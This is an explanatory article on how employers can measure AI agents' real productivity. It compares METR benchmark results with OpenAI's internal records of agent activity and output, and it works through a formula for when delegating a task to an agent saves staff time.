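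The 33-fold gap therefore doesn't measure how much METR exaggerates agents' ability. But many causes of failure at work, such as unclear requests and missing permissions, will also exist in an employer's office, so the workplace records are a better guide for an employer who wants to predict how much an agent will finish next month. METR's tests are better for checking whether a new model is more capable than the last, because the tasks stay the same.

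### More activity and more finished work

Companies can count an agent's activity more easily than its results. OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in mid-August, and The Rundown AI reports that by October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. These totals count time spent repeating a mistake the same as time spent making a discovery. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown a matching rise in scientific output.

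Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. The September report has better evidence about technical support. Researchers were posting fewer requests for help in one of the main support channels, and OpenAI found no sign that they had moved to another channel with human staff. Attendance fell at several teams' regular sessions for helping colleagues with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them. These declines suggest that agents had taken over a recognisable part of somebody's job.

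Researchers have mixed opinions of agents. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This shows that researchers value agents highly, but the question was hypothetical and respondents didn't have to give anyone up. In interviews, people complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work. They credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that came up in the interviews, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

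Demirer, Musolff and Yang, economists outside the AI companies, compared programmers' activity with the software they released. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match.

A team also has to decide what to build, review the code and test it with users, so faster coding speeds up only part of the process. If coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while nothing else changes, each release takes 77% of the original time (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8), and the team can make 30% more of them. These proportions are invented, and some of the extra code may also have been unnecessary, but the example shows how a very large gain on one task can produce a modest gain for the whole job. OpenAI expects the same in research, with the work that is hardest to automate taking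 up more of people's time.

Evidence about Anthropic points to a larger effect. METR found that the company's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But this was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Clearly defined tasks are also the kind that agents do best.

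### When delegating a task saves time

An employer can use a success rate to work out whether delegating a task saves staff time. Suppose the task would take a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and briefing the agent and checking its work take c hours. Suppose also that the person notices every failure and then has to redo the whole task. The average human time is:

c + (1 − p) × T

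The agent saves time on average only if c is less than p × T. For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, briefing and checking must take less than 1.38 hours (0.46 × 3). If they take one hour, the person spends 2.62 hours on average and saves 23 minutes. If they take an hour and a half, the person would, on average, finish sooner without the agent.

OpenAI's success rates give these limits, assuming that the rates for monitoring and serving code apply to three-hour tasks:

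| Task | Success without help | Limit on briefing and checking |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours, all research tasks | 46% | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Six hours, all research tasks | 35% | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| Three hours, monitoring training runs | 79% | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Three hours, code for running and serving models | 25% | 45 minutes |

Each success on the six-hour task saves more time, so its limit is higher than that of the average three-hour task, even though agents fail it more often. But long tasks usually take longer to explain and check, so they may still be a worse choice. An employer can treat a job as a bundle of tasks, delegate those well within the limit, and leave the rest with staff. For example, a law firm might delegate a long search through old correspondence, since a lawyer can quickly check the passages the agent finds, but have a lawyer write a delicate letter to the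 client's brother.

Failed work is often partly useful, which raises the limit. If the person can keep half of the agent's work after each failure on the average three-hour task, the limit rises from 1 hour 23 minutes to 2 hours 11 minutes.

Unnoticed failures have the opposite effect and can take up much more time. Suppose that one failure in ten escapes the check and later takes 20 hours to fix. The average failure then takes up 4.7 hours instead of three (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 20), and the limit for the same task falls to 28 minutes. Errors can also spread into later work. In October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

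Running several agents at once can change how people spend their day more than it reduces their work. For more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. Suppose a researcher delegates four three-hour tasks, spends an hour briefing and checking each one, and then does the failed ones by hand. At a 46% success rate, the four tasks take about ten and a half hours of human time on average instead of 12. Four of those hours are briefing and checking that would not be needed without agents. An ordinary office would also have to weigh the time saved against the price of the agents. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October.

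An employer can collect its own figures for this calculation. For a month, it would pick assignments at random from everything that people in the job do, including work they would never think of delegating. Staff would give each assignment to an agent and record the time they spent explaining, steering, checking and repairing. Before seeing the agent's result, they would also record a separate estimate of how long the assignment would take without it. The employer should keep the record open for several more months and add the cost of any errors found later, because the original timesheets will not include mistakes that escaped the first check.
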